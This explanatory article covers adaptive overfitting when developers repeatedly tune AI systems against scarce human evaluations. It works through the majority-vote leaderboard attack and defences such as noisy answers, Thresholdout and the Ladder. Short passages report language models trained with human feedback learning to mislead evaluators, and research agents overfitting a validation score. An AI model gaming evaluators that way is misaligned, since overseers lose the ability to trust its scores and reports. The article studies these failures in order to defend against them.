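# Adaptive overfitting when many developers tune AI systems against the same scarce human checks

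## How repeated use spoils a test

Adaptive overfitting is the overstatement that builds up in a test score when developers use earlier scores on the same data to choose their systems. It can affect any reused test, and it matters a good deal for AI systems whose quality only people can judge. Human checks, such as a vote between two answers, a graded task or an auditor's verdict, are slow and expensive to run, so developers share a small number of them. They test a system, look at the result, change something and test again.

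The theory predates today's chatbots. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) started from published scientific findings that fail to hold up, and from prediction competitions in which entries did worse on new data than on the public leaderboard. In both cases, people looked at the data, decided what to try next, and then used the same data to measure how well it worked.

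### What a score estimates

Suppose an organizer draws 1,000 yes/no questions at random from a very large supply and keeps the right answers, called labels, secret. The labels might be human verdicts, such as whether a person preferred the left reply in each of 1,000 pairs. These questions are a holdout, which is data that developers keep out of training and use only to measure a system. A system's score is the share of the 1,000 questions it gets right. People want to know its true accuracy, the share it would get right over the whole supply.

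The score comes close to the true accuracy for the same reason that a poll of 1,000 voters comes close to the electorate, which is that lucky and unlucky draws mostly cancel. For a system with a true accuracy of 50%, the typical miss (the standard error) on 1,000 questions is √(0.25/1000), or about 1.6 percentage points, and four times as many questions would halve it. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue that a score justifies conclusions about true performance if the test data are independent of the system, the items are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. An organizer can ensure random sampling and enough items, but the data's independence from the system also depends on what developers do once they start receiving scores.

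Testing many systems does little harm on its own. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound that applies when developers choose all k systems before anyone sees a score. The chance that any of the k scores differs from the system's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of labels. With 1,000 labels and a 95% guarantee, a single system's score is within 4.3 percentage points of its true accuracy. Testing 400 systems widens that margin only to 7.0 points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of k.

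The bound stops applying when a developer looks at a score before building the next system. The score depends on which 1,000 questions the organizer happened to draw, and the next system depends on the score, so those questions are no longer an independent sample for measuring that system. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that current AI benchmarks have this problem even when the test set is hidden and the training data contains no test items.

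A query is any use of a check that gives a developer information, whether a score, a rank or just a pass. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, compare how the worst-case error grows with k queries to a test set of n examples. It grows like √(log k / n) when the queries are chosen without using earlier answers, but can grow like √(k/n) when each query may depend on them.

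### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt showed how to reach that faster rate with a recipe that needs no knowledge of the subject. In a slightly modified form, on the 1,000 hidden labels, it goes like this:

1. The attacker fills in an answer sheet by tossing a coin for each question, submits it and notes the score. The attacker does this k times.
2. If a sheet scored above 50%, the attacker keeps it. If it scored below 50%, the attacker flips every answer on it, which turns a 49% sheet into a 51% sheet.
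3. For each question, the attacker takes the majority answer among the k corrected sheets, and submits the result.

(Blum and Hardt's original discards the sheets that score below chance. Flipping them wastes nothing and keeps the arithmetic clean.)

A coin-toss sheet rarely scores exactly 50%. Its average distance from 50% is half of √(2/(πn)), which for 1,000 labels is 1.26 points. After the correction, then, each sheet is right on any given question with a probability of about 51.3%. That is a feeble advantage, but the sheets are independent of one another, and a majority vote adds the advantages up. Over k sheets the combined advantage grows in proportion to k while the random scatter grows only like √k. The reported accuracy of the majority sheet comes out at approximately

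Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below a given value. For k = 20 the quantity in the brackets is 0.113 and the reported accuracy is about 54.5%. For k = 400 it is 0.505, and the reported accuracy is about 69%.

The true accuracy stays at 50%, because the attacker has learned something about these 1,000 labels but nothing about any other question in the supply. Yet an outsider who applied the usual significance test to the 54.5% would find it nearly three standard errors above chance and conclude that the effect is real.

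Dwork and colleagues get the same square root with a different example. An analyst has n samples of d unrelated attributes, all pure noise, and looks for a combination whose average isn't zero. The analyst records whether each attribute's sample average is positive or negative, then adds up the attributes with those signs. The resulting model has a true value of zero, but its expected value on the sample is √(2d/(πn)).

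Blum and Hardt also tested their version of the attack on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them for the public leaderboard. The attack moved the leaderboard score well away from chance, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed near chance. Rounding the published scores doesn't prevent this, because their theorem holds as long as each score is accurate to within 1/√n, which is about three percentage points for 1,000 labels.

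Ordinary development resembles the coin-toss procedure in that developers try a change, keep it if the score goes up, drop it if the score goes down, and then merge the changes they kept. But their changes usually have real effects, and their systems already get the easy questions right, which leaves fewer questions on which luck can affect the score. Feldman and colleagues found that tests with many possible answers are much harder to overfit than yes/no tests. Their best attack on ImageNet, a test of 50,000 images in 1,000 categories, gained about 3% after 5,000 queries, and they doubt that a well-meaning practitioner would find such an attack by accident.

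The attack still works on language-model benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi ran a version in which each "sheet" is a rule that sends every prompt to one of two models, and it inflated scores on real benchmarks. They leave open how often normal development runs into the problem. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) offers a hint about AI agents that do the development themselves. It reports that Claude-based research agents, told to maximize a validation score at all costs, had a validation result more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. But those agents had access to the validation data, which a hidden test would not allow. The formula is best read as a measure of how much a check can leak to someone trying to exploit it, and it is a poor predictor of leakage to anyone else.

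### Twenty developers, one test

Now let 20 developers make 20 submissions each to the same 1,000 labels. The organizer answers 400 queries in all.

With separate feedback, each developer sees only their own scores and can combine 20 sheets to reach about 54.5%. The top score in the table will be roughly two points higher, because the best of 20 lucky scores is luckier than the average one (selection bias).

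With pooled feedback, every developer sees everyone's sheets and scores, so any of them can combine all 400 sheets and report 69%. If they all do this, the table shows 20 systems at 69%, though none is more accurate than a coin toss. The overstatement rises from 4.5 points to 19, even though the organizer has scored no more sheets than before, apart from the final submissions. Under separate feedback, each developer would need 400 submissions of their own to reach 69%, or 8,000 across the group.

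A cap on submissions per developer therefore limits the damage only to the extent that developers cannot learn from one another. To pool their results fully, developers need both the scores and the systems that earned them. A published score gives rivals little to combine if nobody outside the company can inspect the system, but much more if anyone can download the model and read a paper on how its makers trained it.

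### Three ways a check can fail

The attacker's gain comes entirely from luck. Developers can also raise a score in misleading ways that have little to do with luck.

**Overfitting to the sample** means gaining from chance features of the particular judgments the organizer collected. The 69% is an example, because it would fall back to 50% on a new batch of 1,000 labels from the same supply.

**Specializing to the tested tasks** means really improving on what a check contains while neglecting what it leaves out. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which professionals compare AI work products with those of human experts in 44 occupations. The tasks are one-shot computer work with the full context in the prompt, and they exclude work that needs tacit knowledge or communication with other people. The OpenAI team raised GPT-5's win rate by five points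 with a general prompt that told the model to check its files and their layout. This improvement is real and would very likely appear on new tasks of the same kind. But a developer who pursued only such gains could end up with a system that makes polished slide decks but cannot work out what a vague client wants, and the win rate would not reflect that weakness. Performance did fall when the team gave models less context.

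**Exploiting the judge's errors** means winning approval through mistakes that human judges make systematically. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve. Training raised human approval by 6.0 and 9.4 points in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators made more errors than before, and some were fully confident in wrong answers. A fresh panel of similar evaluators with the same time and tools would presumably be misled in the same ways.

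The theory of reused samples covers only overfitting to the sample, not the other two failures. In that theory, "true performance" means the average over the population that the sample came from, under the same scoring rule. If the population contains only tidy tasks, or if the scoring rule is "an evaluator approved", a score can match true performance exactly while the system is bad at the job. Freiesleben and Zezulka draw the same boundary. Their three conditions support inferences to new items from the same source, but claims about other tasks need further assumptions, supported by separate evidence. Statistical remedies such as adding noise to the scores do not fix either of the other two failures.

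Luck, neglect and errors of judgment all look the same to a developer, because the score went up in each case. Telling them apart takes a second measurement. Fresh judgments of the same kind expose luck, tasks of a different kind expose neglect, and better judges or an answer key expose errors of judgment.

### Why human checks are especially exposed

The textbook cure for overfitting to a sample is to collect new data whenever a decision has drawn on the old. Dwork and colleagues call this "usually costly and often impractical". The fallback is to split the existing data, but the pieces quickly become too small. Splitting 1,000 labels among 20 queries gives each query 50 labels and a standard error of seven percentage points, while splitting them among 400 gives each only two or three labels.

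In the attack formula only the ratio k/n counts, so a test with a fifth of the labels tolerates a fifth of the queries. Human checks sit at the small end. GDPval's open set has 220 tasks. On a yes/no test of that size, 20 coin-toss submissions would yield a reported 59.5%, and 400 would yield 86%. (GDPval itself is a harder target than that. Its experts grade new work each time, so luck in a single verdict does not carry over to the next submission. Luck in the choice of the 220 tasks does.)

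A larger sample requires paying for more expert time. For the charts in their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine expert comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model, and each took over an hour on average. That is about a working year of expert time per model, or less where a grader ranked several models in one sitting. Medical tests are also expensive. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a test for medical AI, budgeted about 80 physician-hours and paid roughly 860,000 yen to write and review 80 cases. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted grading rubrics, at about $29.50 each, compared with two cents each for rubrics written by a language model.

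Developers can use models as judges to help close a gap like that, but model judges have biases of their own, such as a preference for their own output, and correcting those biases also takes human labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* examined how far such corrections can go and concluded, in its subtitle, that a model judge "won't beat twice the data". Doubling a sample of 220 would help, but it wouldn't narrow the gap much.

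Human judges also disagree, and how much depends heavily on the question. Evaluators in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), who judged AI work as a reasonable client would, agreed 94.4% of the time on whether the work passed, but only 56.9% of the time on whether one of two deliverables was better or the two tied. Expert reviewers for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) agreed on 44.4% to 73.3% of verdicts across four measures of chatbot behavior. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

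In a simple model where one answer in every pair is really better and judges err independently and equally often, 71% agreement means that each judge picks the better answer about 82% of the time. These errors shrink a system's true lead over a rival by about a third in the votes but leave the random scatter the same size, so the organizer needs roughly 2.4 times as many judgments to detect the lead as with perfect judges. The extra judgments help only with independent errors. When judges share a mistake, they agree with one another, which raises the agreement rate.

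## Noisy answers from a fixed sample

An organizer who cannot get more human judgments can still control what developers learn from the ones already collected. The best-studied method is to add random noise to every score before reporting it. Noise makes each score less accurate, but it can reduce the largest error over a long series of scores, because developers who see only noisy scores have less to fit their systems to.

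### The query game and its error scales

Theorists study this as a game between an organizer and a developer. The organizer holds n random items from a large population, such as pairs of replies with a person's vote on each pair. The developer asks a *statistical query*, a rule that gives every possible item a number between 0 and 1, and wants to know the rule's average over the whole population. For example, "How often does my system agree with the voters?" is a statistical query whose rule gives 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. The organizer answers, and the developer uses all the answers so far to choose the next query, continuing for k queries.

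The organizer's error is the largest gap between any of the k answers and the population average it estimates. This definition counts only the worst answer because developers tend to publish their highest score, which is the one most likely to have a large error.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, set the two familiar rates for plain averages beside the rate for noisy answers. For 1,000 judgments, with constants dropped, the three work out as follows:

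| How the organizer answers | Error grows like | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averages, queries fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 7 points | 10 points |
| Plain averages, adaptive queries | √(k / n) | 32 points | no guarantee |
| Averages plus calibrated noise, adaptive queries | k^(1/4) / √n | 10 points | 32 points |

The true constants differ from row to row, so the table shows how fast the errors grow but is a poor guide to their exact size. On these scales, adding noise lets the organizer answer 10,000 adaptive queries about as well as they could answer 100 with plain averages. Even the middle row assumes that the organizer rounds the averages, because the exact answer to a cleverly built query could encode the whole sample in its decimal places.

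### Why blurred answers resist overfitting

The method comes from differential privacy, a definition computer scientists devised for publishing statistics about a dataset without exposing anyone in it. A procedure satisfies the definition if swapping one record for another changes the probability of any output by at most a small factor, e^ε, which is about 1.01 when ε = 0.01. A common looser version also allows a tiny probability δ of a bigger change. In a sample of 1,000 votes, swapping one vote moves a score by at most 0.1 points. If the organizer adds about 10 points of noise, a reader can tell almost nothing about that vote from the result.

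A thought experiment shows why hiding individual votes should prevent overfitting. Suppose a developer uses any method to build a system from the noisy answers. If one judgment in the sample were swapped with a fresh one from the population, the developer would have received nearly the same answers and built the same system with nearly the same probability. The fresh judgment would now be inside the sample and the old one outside, so the system cannot do noticeably better, on average, on judgments inside the sample than on those outside it. The gap between its sample average and its population average is at most about ε. Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, describe this observation as folklore and attribute it to the computer scientist Frank McSherry.

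The swap argument covers only average behavior, and a guarantee also has to rule out rare large errors. Dwork and colleagues proved such a guarantee in their founding paper, and Jung and colleagues later gave a more elementary proof. They imagine redrawing the dataset, once all the answers are out, from all the datasets that could have led to those answers, weighted by how likely each one is. The redrawn dataset has the same statistical relation to the answers as the real one, so the answers must fit it equally well. They can fit a random redraw only if they are close to the average over all redraws, and privacy keeps that average close to the population value.

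The privacy guarantee holds whatever a developer does with the answers, so the organizer does not need to know how developers work. But the guarantee weakens with each answer, and the rate at which it weakens explains the k^(1/4). One answer with noise of size σ causes a privacy loss of about 1/(nσ). Over k answers, the losses partly cancel and add up to about √k/(nσ). The total error is therefore the noise σ plus an overfitting error of roughly √k/(nσ). More noise increases the first term and reduces the second, and the two are equal when σ = k^(1/4)/√n.

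Noise of this size weakens the coin-toss attack. With 1,000 labels and exact scores, 100 coin-toss sheets would yield a reported accuracy of 60%. With 10 points of noise on every score, the attacker misjudges about 45% of the sheets, and the majority answer matches only about 51.6% of the hidden labels.

### The reusable holdout

Blurring every answer is wasteful if most answers only confirm what a developer already believed. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a procedure named Thresholdout that reveals more only when the holdout disagrees. The developer has full access to a training set. The organizer keeps the holdout and sets a threshold, say four points, and a budget of corrections. Each query then goes through these steps:

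1. The organizer computes the query's average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. The organizer adds random noise to the threshold and compares it with the gap between the two averages.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, the organizer returns the training average. The developer learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If the gap is above it, the organizer returns the holdout average with noise added, and takes one correction off the budget.
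5. Once the budget runs out, the organizer stops answering.

The number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than n². Someone who rarely overfits the training set can therefore keep making queries almost indefinitely, but frequent overfitting soon uses up the allowed corrections.

The team tested the procedure on 20,000 synthetic records, half in the training set and half in the holdout. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and exceeded a minimum size in both. The analyst then took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and combined them by majority vote to predict the label. This classifier scored over 63% on both the training set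 and the ordinary holdout. When the analyst used the holdout through Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy was correct to within the four percentage points that the threshold allowed. In a second experiment, the team gave 20 of the attributes a weak real link to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

These results are averages over 100 runs, but they cover only one analyst's strategy, and the experiments used less noise than the proof requires. By the theorem's formulas, answering 100 queries to within 10 points at 95% confidence, with a budget of 10 corrections, would take about 14 million holdout items.

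A human check may have no training set of the same kind, but the theorem works with any advance estimate. A developer could submit a system along with a predicted win rate, and the organizer could confirm or correct the prediction. *The Everlasting Database* (2018) turns the correction budget into a price. The data holder runs Thresholdout, charges a fee for every query and a far higher one for queries that overfit, and spends the income on a new sample about 2.7 times as large when the old one is exhausted. With such fees for human checks, the developers who wear out a sample would pay for its replacement.

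### The limit near n² queries

Even with noise, a fixed sample can accurately answer only a limited number of adaptive queries. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that, with a sample of n items, no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries for every possible population. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n², which adding noise already achieves. Both proofs rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also require data with so many attributes that the number of possible items far exceeds the sample size, a condition that judgments of free text easily meet.

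In the proofs, an attacker reconstructs the hidden sample using fingerprinting codes, which let a film distributor mark every customer's copy so that a pirated copy can be traced to the customers who leaked it. The attacker treats each item in the sample as a customer and the organizer's answers as the pirated copy. Accurate answers have to depend on the items in the sample, so patterns in the answers identify those items one after another. Hardt and Ullman's attack needs roughly n² queries for each of the n items, while Steinke and Ullman's interactive code finds nearly all of them in about n² queries overall. Once the attacker knows the sample, it asks a query whose answer on the sample differs sharply from its answer on the population.

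The attack uses cryptography because an organizer might otherwise evaluate a query on items outside the sample. The attacker encrypts the query so that only someone who holds an item can read the query's value on it. An ordinary leaderboard, noisy or not, uses only a system's results on the sample, so the attack needs no cryptography there and works even when everyone knows the population.

With 1,000 human judgments, the n² limit would allow a million queries, but only at a fixed and rather loose accuracy. By the scale in the table, keeping the error within τ allows about τ⁴n² queries, so 1,000 judgments allow about 100 queries at an error of 10 points and about six at five points. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) reports that this trade-off is essentially the best possible for methods whose answers must also match the sample, and it narrows the gap that remains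 for other methods.

Organizers might prefer a fixed rule, such as rounding, to random noise. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, proved that any deterministic method can fail after roughly n queries if the analyst has unlimited computing power. Their attacker lists every dataset that fits the answers so far and simulates the organizer's rule on all of them. The attacker then finds a query for which any accurate answer rules out a sizable share of the list, and repeats this until the sample is exposed. Random noise defeats the simulation, but a method with b random bits can stay accurate for only about n + b queries, so answering n² queries requires about n² bits. The team's first version, in July 2026, covered two special cases, and a revision extended the result with a proof that they obtained using ChatGPT.

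Cohen and colleagues show that when analysts have limited computing power, as real developers do, a deterministic method can match a noisy one by drawing a few random-looking bits from the sample itself and expanding them with a pseudorandom generator. In practice, an organizer can use a standard random number generator and need not worry much about this result.

### An adversary who knows the population

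In the general n² proofs, the attacker chooses both the population and the queries. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, object that someone who already knows the population would have little reason to ask about it. Developers test chatbots on human voters because nobody knows what the voters prefer.

They therefore split the adversary into two parties who cannot communicate. One picks the population and supplies the sample, and the other asks the queries without inside knowledge. The limit of n² queries still holds in this fairer game. In their construction, every item contains a public encryption key. The analyst learns the key through the first few queries and encrypts the later ones, so the organizer can again read their values only on the sample. This requires a stronger assumption, that public-key cryptography exists, and the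 paper proves that every attack built along these lines needs it. No such attack can therefore beat an organizer with unlimited computing power. Whether some other kind of attack could is still an open question.

The reply answers the objection logically, but a population with encryption keys planted in it is very different from a stock of human votes. The limit rules out an efficient method that works for every population, but not methods that use knowledge of a particular population. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) shows that an efficient method needs a sample that grows only like log k if everyone can sample from a known source and the real population is not too concentrated relative to that source. A yes/no test qualifies when anyone can generate the questions and only the human answers are unknown. However, the required sample also grows like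 1/τ⁴, where τ is the allowed error. An allowed error of 10 points therefore multiplies the sample by 10,000 before any constants, which makes the method impractical for most human checks.

### Random subsets and fewer rounds

An organizer can get the benefit of added noise by answering each query from a random subsample. In *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2024), the organizer draws some judgments at random from the stock, takes a yes/no vote from each, and reports the share of yes votes. The randomness of the draw replaces the added noise, and the required sample again grows like √k, where k is the number of queries. With n = 1,000 judgments and k = 100 queries, each answer uses on the order of n/√k = 100 judgments, which gives a standard error of five percentage points.

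Grading a random subset of the tasks suits human checks rather well. When experts must grade every new output, as in GDPval, it costs less than grading all the tasks and reveals less about them.

Organizers can also limit how often developers react to answers. A round is a batch of queries that developers choose before seeing any of the batch's answers. Dwork and colleagues show that with k queries in r rounds on n judgments, the error grows like √(r·log k / n), even if the organizer doesn't know where one round ends and the next begins. For 1,000 judgments and two rounds, the error is about 10 points for 100 queries and 14 for 10,000, compared with 32 for 10,000 queries when the organizer adds noise instead. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations. When an analyst asked 400 queries at once and then a last one built from the answers, splitting the data between the two rounds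 gave the lowest error. Gaussian noise reduced the error when the analyst asked 400 queries one after another.

An organizer can impose rounds by publishing all results on the same few days each year. The number of developers then matters much less, because the error bound depends on the number of queries only through its logarithm.

### Counting what developers could have seen

The error scales are calculated as if one person had asked all k queries. With many developers, it matters who sees which answers, and a theorem about description length in the holdout paper by Dwork and colleagues can be used to calculate how much.

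Suppose that any system chosen in advance has at most a β chance of a misleading score, and that a developer's feedback can take at most N different forms, or transcripts. The probability that the developer's final system has a misleading score is then at most N·β, by the theorem. This is because, once the developer's way of working is fixed, including any coin tosses, each possible transcript leads to one final system. Someone could therefore list all the candidates before the organizer collects any judgments, so the usual bound for a fixed list applies.

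Suppose 20 developers share 2,000 judgments, and each developer receives 10 one-bit answers, such as pass or fail, before submitting a final system. If a score counts as misleading when it is off by more than ε, the standard bound on the probability of a misleading score for a system chosen in advance is β = 2·exp(−2ε²·2000).

With separate feedback, each developer can see 2¹⁰ = 1,024 transcripts, which makes 20,480 candidate systems for the whole group. Setting 20,480 · 2·exp(−4000ε²) equal to 0.05 gives

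ε = √(ln(819,200) / 4000) ≈ 0.058.

With 95% confidence, all 20 final scores are within 5.8 points of their true values. With pooled feedback, every developer sees all 200 answers, and the number of possible transcripts rises to 2²⁰⁰. The same calculation then gives a margin of 18.9 points for any one final system and 19.1 for all 20 together. If nobody got feedback, the margin for all 20 would be 4.1 points.

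These numbers are calculated upper bounds, and real developers may overfit far less. With separate feedback, the bound depends on the number of developers only through its logarithm. With pooled feedback, that number multiplies the bits each developer sees, so the organizer would need more than 21,000 judgments to bring the bound back to 5.8 points.

The bound for separate feedback assumes that developers do not share what they learn. If each developer also learned all the feedback given to three rivals, for instance through published papers or new hires, the bound would rise to 9.3 points. More detailed answers also raise it. An exact score out of 2,000 carries about 11 bits, and with ten such scores per developer, the bound is 14.4 points even if nobody shares anything.

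Rare passes, by contrast, lower the bound a great deal. If the organizer of the pooled check stops after the fifth pass, only about 2.6 billion of the 2²⁰⁰ transcripts remain possible, and the bound for all 20 systems falls from 19.1 points to 8.4. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) bases a scheme for scientific research on this effect. Its holdout reveals only whether a hypothesis passed, and it can reject exponentially many false hypotheses as long as the researcher stops after a few have passed.

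If an organizer expects developers to pool their results, a simpler option is to lock away half of the judgments and use them once, on the final systems. With 1,000 untouched judgments, the bound for all 20 systems is 5.8 points, however much the developers shared. This matches the guarantee for separate feedback without relying on anyone to keep results private, but feedback during development has to come from the other 1,000 judgments.

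### When there are only a few hundred judgments

Many human checks are smaller than any of these examples. For 300 judgments and 10 adaptive queries, the balanced noise is about 10 points, compared with an ordinary standard error of 2.9 points. Two equally good systems would typically score around 10 points apart because of noise alone, so a developer would have little chance of noticing a real three-point improvement.

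The formal guarantees are weaker still. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) gives explicit constants for Gaussian noise and shows that adding it beats plain sample splitting only when both the sample and the number of rounds are large. For 300 judgments, 10 queries and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives an error bound of about 62 points even at the most favorable noise level, which is too loose to be useful. Splitting the sample into ten sets of 30 gives a bound of about 32 points, which is also of little use.

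Later proofs have improved the constants. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier work had little impact on practice, and their bounds beat sample splitting at much smaller sample sizes than before. *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity* (2021) uses the variance of the query values in such bounds instead of their possible range, which helps when the values vary little.

Rogers and colleagues' own method, Guess and Check, lets an analyst propose an estimate and a margin of error, computed in any way, and then tests the proposal on a separate holdout. It returns the proposal unchanged if it passes and widens later guarantees if it fails. The proof again relies on counting possible transcripts. In their experiments, Guess and Check beat the worst-case bounds by orders of magnitude, and beat sample splitting even at modest sample sizes, because an analyst who isn't trying to cheat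 rarely fails the check.

On the smallest samples, though, coarse answers do better than noisy ones. If a single developer receives ten pass/fail answers based on 300 judgments, the final system's score is within about 13 points of the truth at 95% confidence. This margin requires no added noise, but it covers only the final system, whereas the 62-point margin covers all ten scores along the way.

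## Limited feedback and limited submissions in competitions

In a typical machine-learning competition, hundreds of teams tune their entries against one hidden set of labels for weeks or months. To protect the labels, the organizer holds some back until the end, limits how often teams can get scores on the rest, and limits the precision of those scores. Organizers rarely add noise to the scores.

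### A public part and a final part

Participants receive a training set with answers and a test set without them, and they submit a predicted answer for every test item. The organizer scores one part of the test set for a public leaderboard and saves the other for the final ranking. According to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, the competition platform Kaggle usually splits the test set at random and releases the items without marking which part each one belongs to. In some contests, it also withholds nearly all the test items.

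Kaggle scores every submission on both parts of the test but reveals the final-part scores only after the deadline (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025, *Kaggle Chronicles*). Because no team could adjust its entries in response to those scores, the ordinary bound for systems chosen in advance applies to them. If 200 teams each nominate two entries on a yes/no test with 8,400 final labels, all 400 final scores are within 2.4 percentage points of their true values at 95% confidence.

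The public score can still mislead people when the two parts come from different periods. In Kaggle's M5 contest, teams forecast Walmart's sales, first for a period with live feedback and then for a later one. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because sales had risen every previous June. In June 2016 sales did not rise as expected, and some of the public top 100 fell far down the rankings. They had specialized to the public period, and they could not have detected the problem with more labels from that period.

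Bönisch and Losaria find that, across Kaggle's contests, a participant's score typically moves by 5–10% of the range of public scores when the final part of the test data replaces the public part. This figure counts moves in both directions, so it includes ordinary sampling error as well as any overfitting.

Reserving part of the test data for the final ranking doesn't protect the public leaderboard, which participants watch throughout the contest. To protect the leaderboard, Kaggle rounds scores and caps submissions. At the time of Blum and Hardt's paper, Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the majority-vote attack. Submission caps slow the attack, but they also give honest teams fewer chances to improve their models.

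Some organizers also keep the size of the test secret. In the forum thread *Test set size and final submission selection*, a participant in a DrivenData contest asked how many exams the test contained, to judge which score differences were noise. The organizers declined to answer. The majority-vote attack works without knowing which items count toward the public score, so this secrecy mostly burdens honest participants.

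### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own proposal, the Ladder, gives feedback only on clear progress. The organizer chooses a step, say five points, and handles each submission as follows:

1. The organizer computes the score on the public labels and keeps it secret.
2. If the score beats the participant's displayed best by more than five points, the organizer rounds it to the nearest five points and displays it.
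3. Otherwise the display stays as it was.

Suppose a participant's first entry scores 61.3% and the display shows 60%. The next two entries score 63.9% and 58%, and the display still shows 60%, so the participant cannot tell which was better. A fourth entry scores 66.2%, and the display moves to 65%.

The organizer now promises only that the displayed score will stay close to the true accuracy of the best entry so far. The other entries need no accurate score. The n² limit on adaptive queries doesn't apply to this much weaker promise, because participants get so little feedback that they have little to fit their entries to.

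Counting the possible sequences of feedback gives a bound on overfitting. If the displayed score rises in five-point steps, it can rise at most 20 times, however many entries the participant submits. For 1,000 submissions, there are fewer than 10⁴² possible sequences of displayed scores, compared with about 10³⁰⁰⁰ sequences of exact scores on 1,000 labels. Each sequence leads to one fixed list of entries, as in the transcript argument for pass/fail answers. With 10,000 labels, the count implies with 95% confidence that the hidden scores of all 1,000 entries are within about seven points of their true scores. The displayed score can also lag behind the best hidden score by up to one step, so the guarantee for the displayed score is about 12 points in total.

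Smaller steps reduce the lag but allow more rises. At the best compromise, the error grows like

(log k / n)^(1/3)

for k submissions and n labels. (Blum and Hardt's theorem has log(kn) in place of log k, and a later proof removed the n.) They also prove that no method can do better than √(log k / n), even if participants choose all their entries in advance.

How much data the Ladder saves depends on k, the number of submissions. With constants dropped, keeping the error to 10 percentage points over 10,000 submissions takes about a million labels with plain averages, about 10,000 with calibrated noise, and about 9,000 with the Ladder. At that scale the Ladder saves little over calibrated noise, which would also give an accurate answer to every query. For a million submissions, calibrated noise takes 100,000 labels and the Ladder takes 14,000.

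Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, shows that displaying each participant's best score so far, coarsely rounded, is enough, so step 2 does not need its separate margin. Zheng also points out that precision requires many labels. Limiting the error to one percentage point takes on the order of a million, and with the constants included, the proof requires about 15 million for 1,000 submissions. Few contests have that many, and an organizer who did might do better to release them as training data.

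In later work, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* cuts the feedback to one bit per query for AI research agents, and Allouah and Duchi extend the method to several scores at once.

### A replay of a Kaggle contest

A good step size is hard to choose before a contest starts, so Blum and Hardt also wrote a version that sets the required margin of improvement from the data. To change the displayed score, a new entry must beat the previous best by at least one standard error of the difference between them, which the organizer calculates by comparing the two entries item by item. The display then shows the new score almost exactly.

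Blum and Hardt tested this version on the submissions to Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, in which 200 teams made 1,830 submissions. The organizers had used 3,600 of the 12,000 test items for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final one. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to the 1,785 submissions that Kaggle had processed successfully and recalculated both rankings. The sixth and eighth entries swapped places in the final top ten, and the fifth, sixth and seventh changed order in the public top ten.

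Little overfitting had occurred in this contest, so the replay could not show whether the Ladder prevents it. The replay does show that an organizer can withhold most of the scores and still get nearly the same ranking. Blum and Hardt also compared the leader of the public top ten with each of the other nine on the final data. After a correction for multiple tests, only the eighth and ninth entries differed significantly from the leader, so even the original order meant little among the top entries.

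Zheng found a flaw in the automatic margin, however. A participant submits an answer sheet that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero in each new submission. A swap that corrects both answers raises the score by 2/n. The margin for two changed answers is only about 1.4/n, so the displayed score changes and the participant learns that both new answers are right. By repeating this, the participant can work out the hidden labels a pair at a time. A fixed step of several points blocks the attack because a single swap changes the score by far less than that.

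### Adding noise to the Ladder

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) introduced the Shaky Ladder, which adds random noise to the Ladder's comparison with the previous best score and to any new score it displays. Its error shrinks like n^(−0.4), compared with n^(−1/3) for the original. The proof uses differential privacy, and it gets the faster rate because only the few submissions that change the displayed score use up much of the privacy budget.

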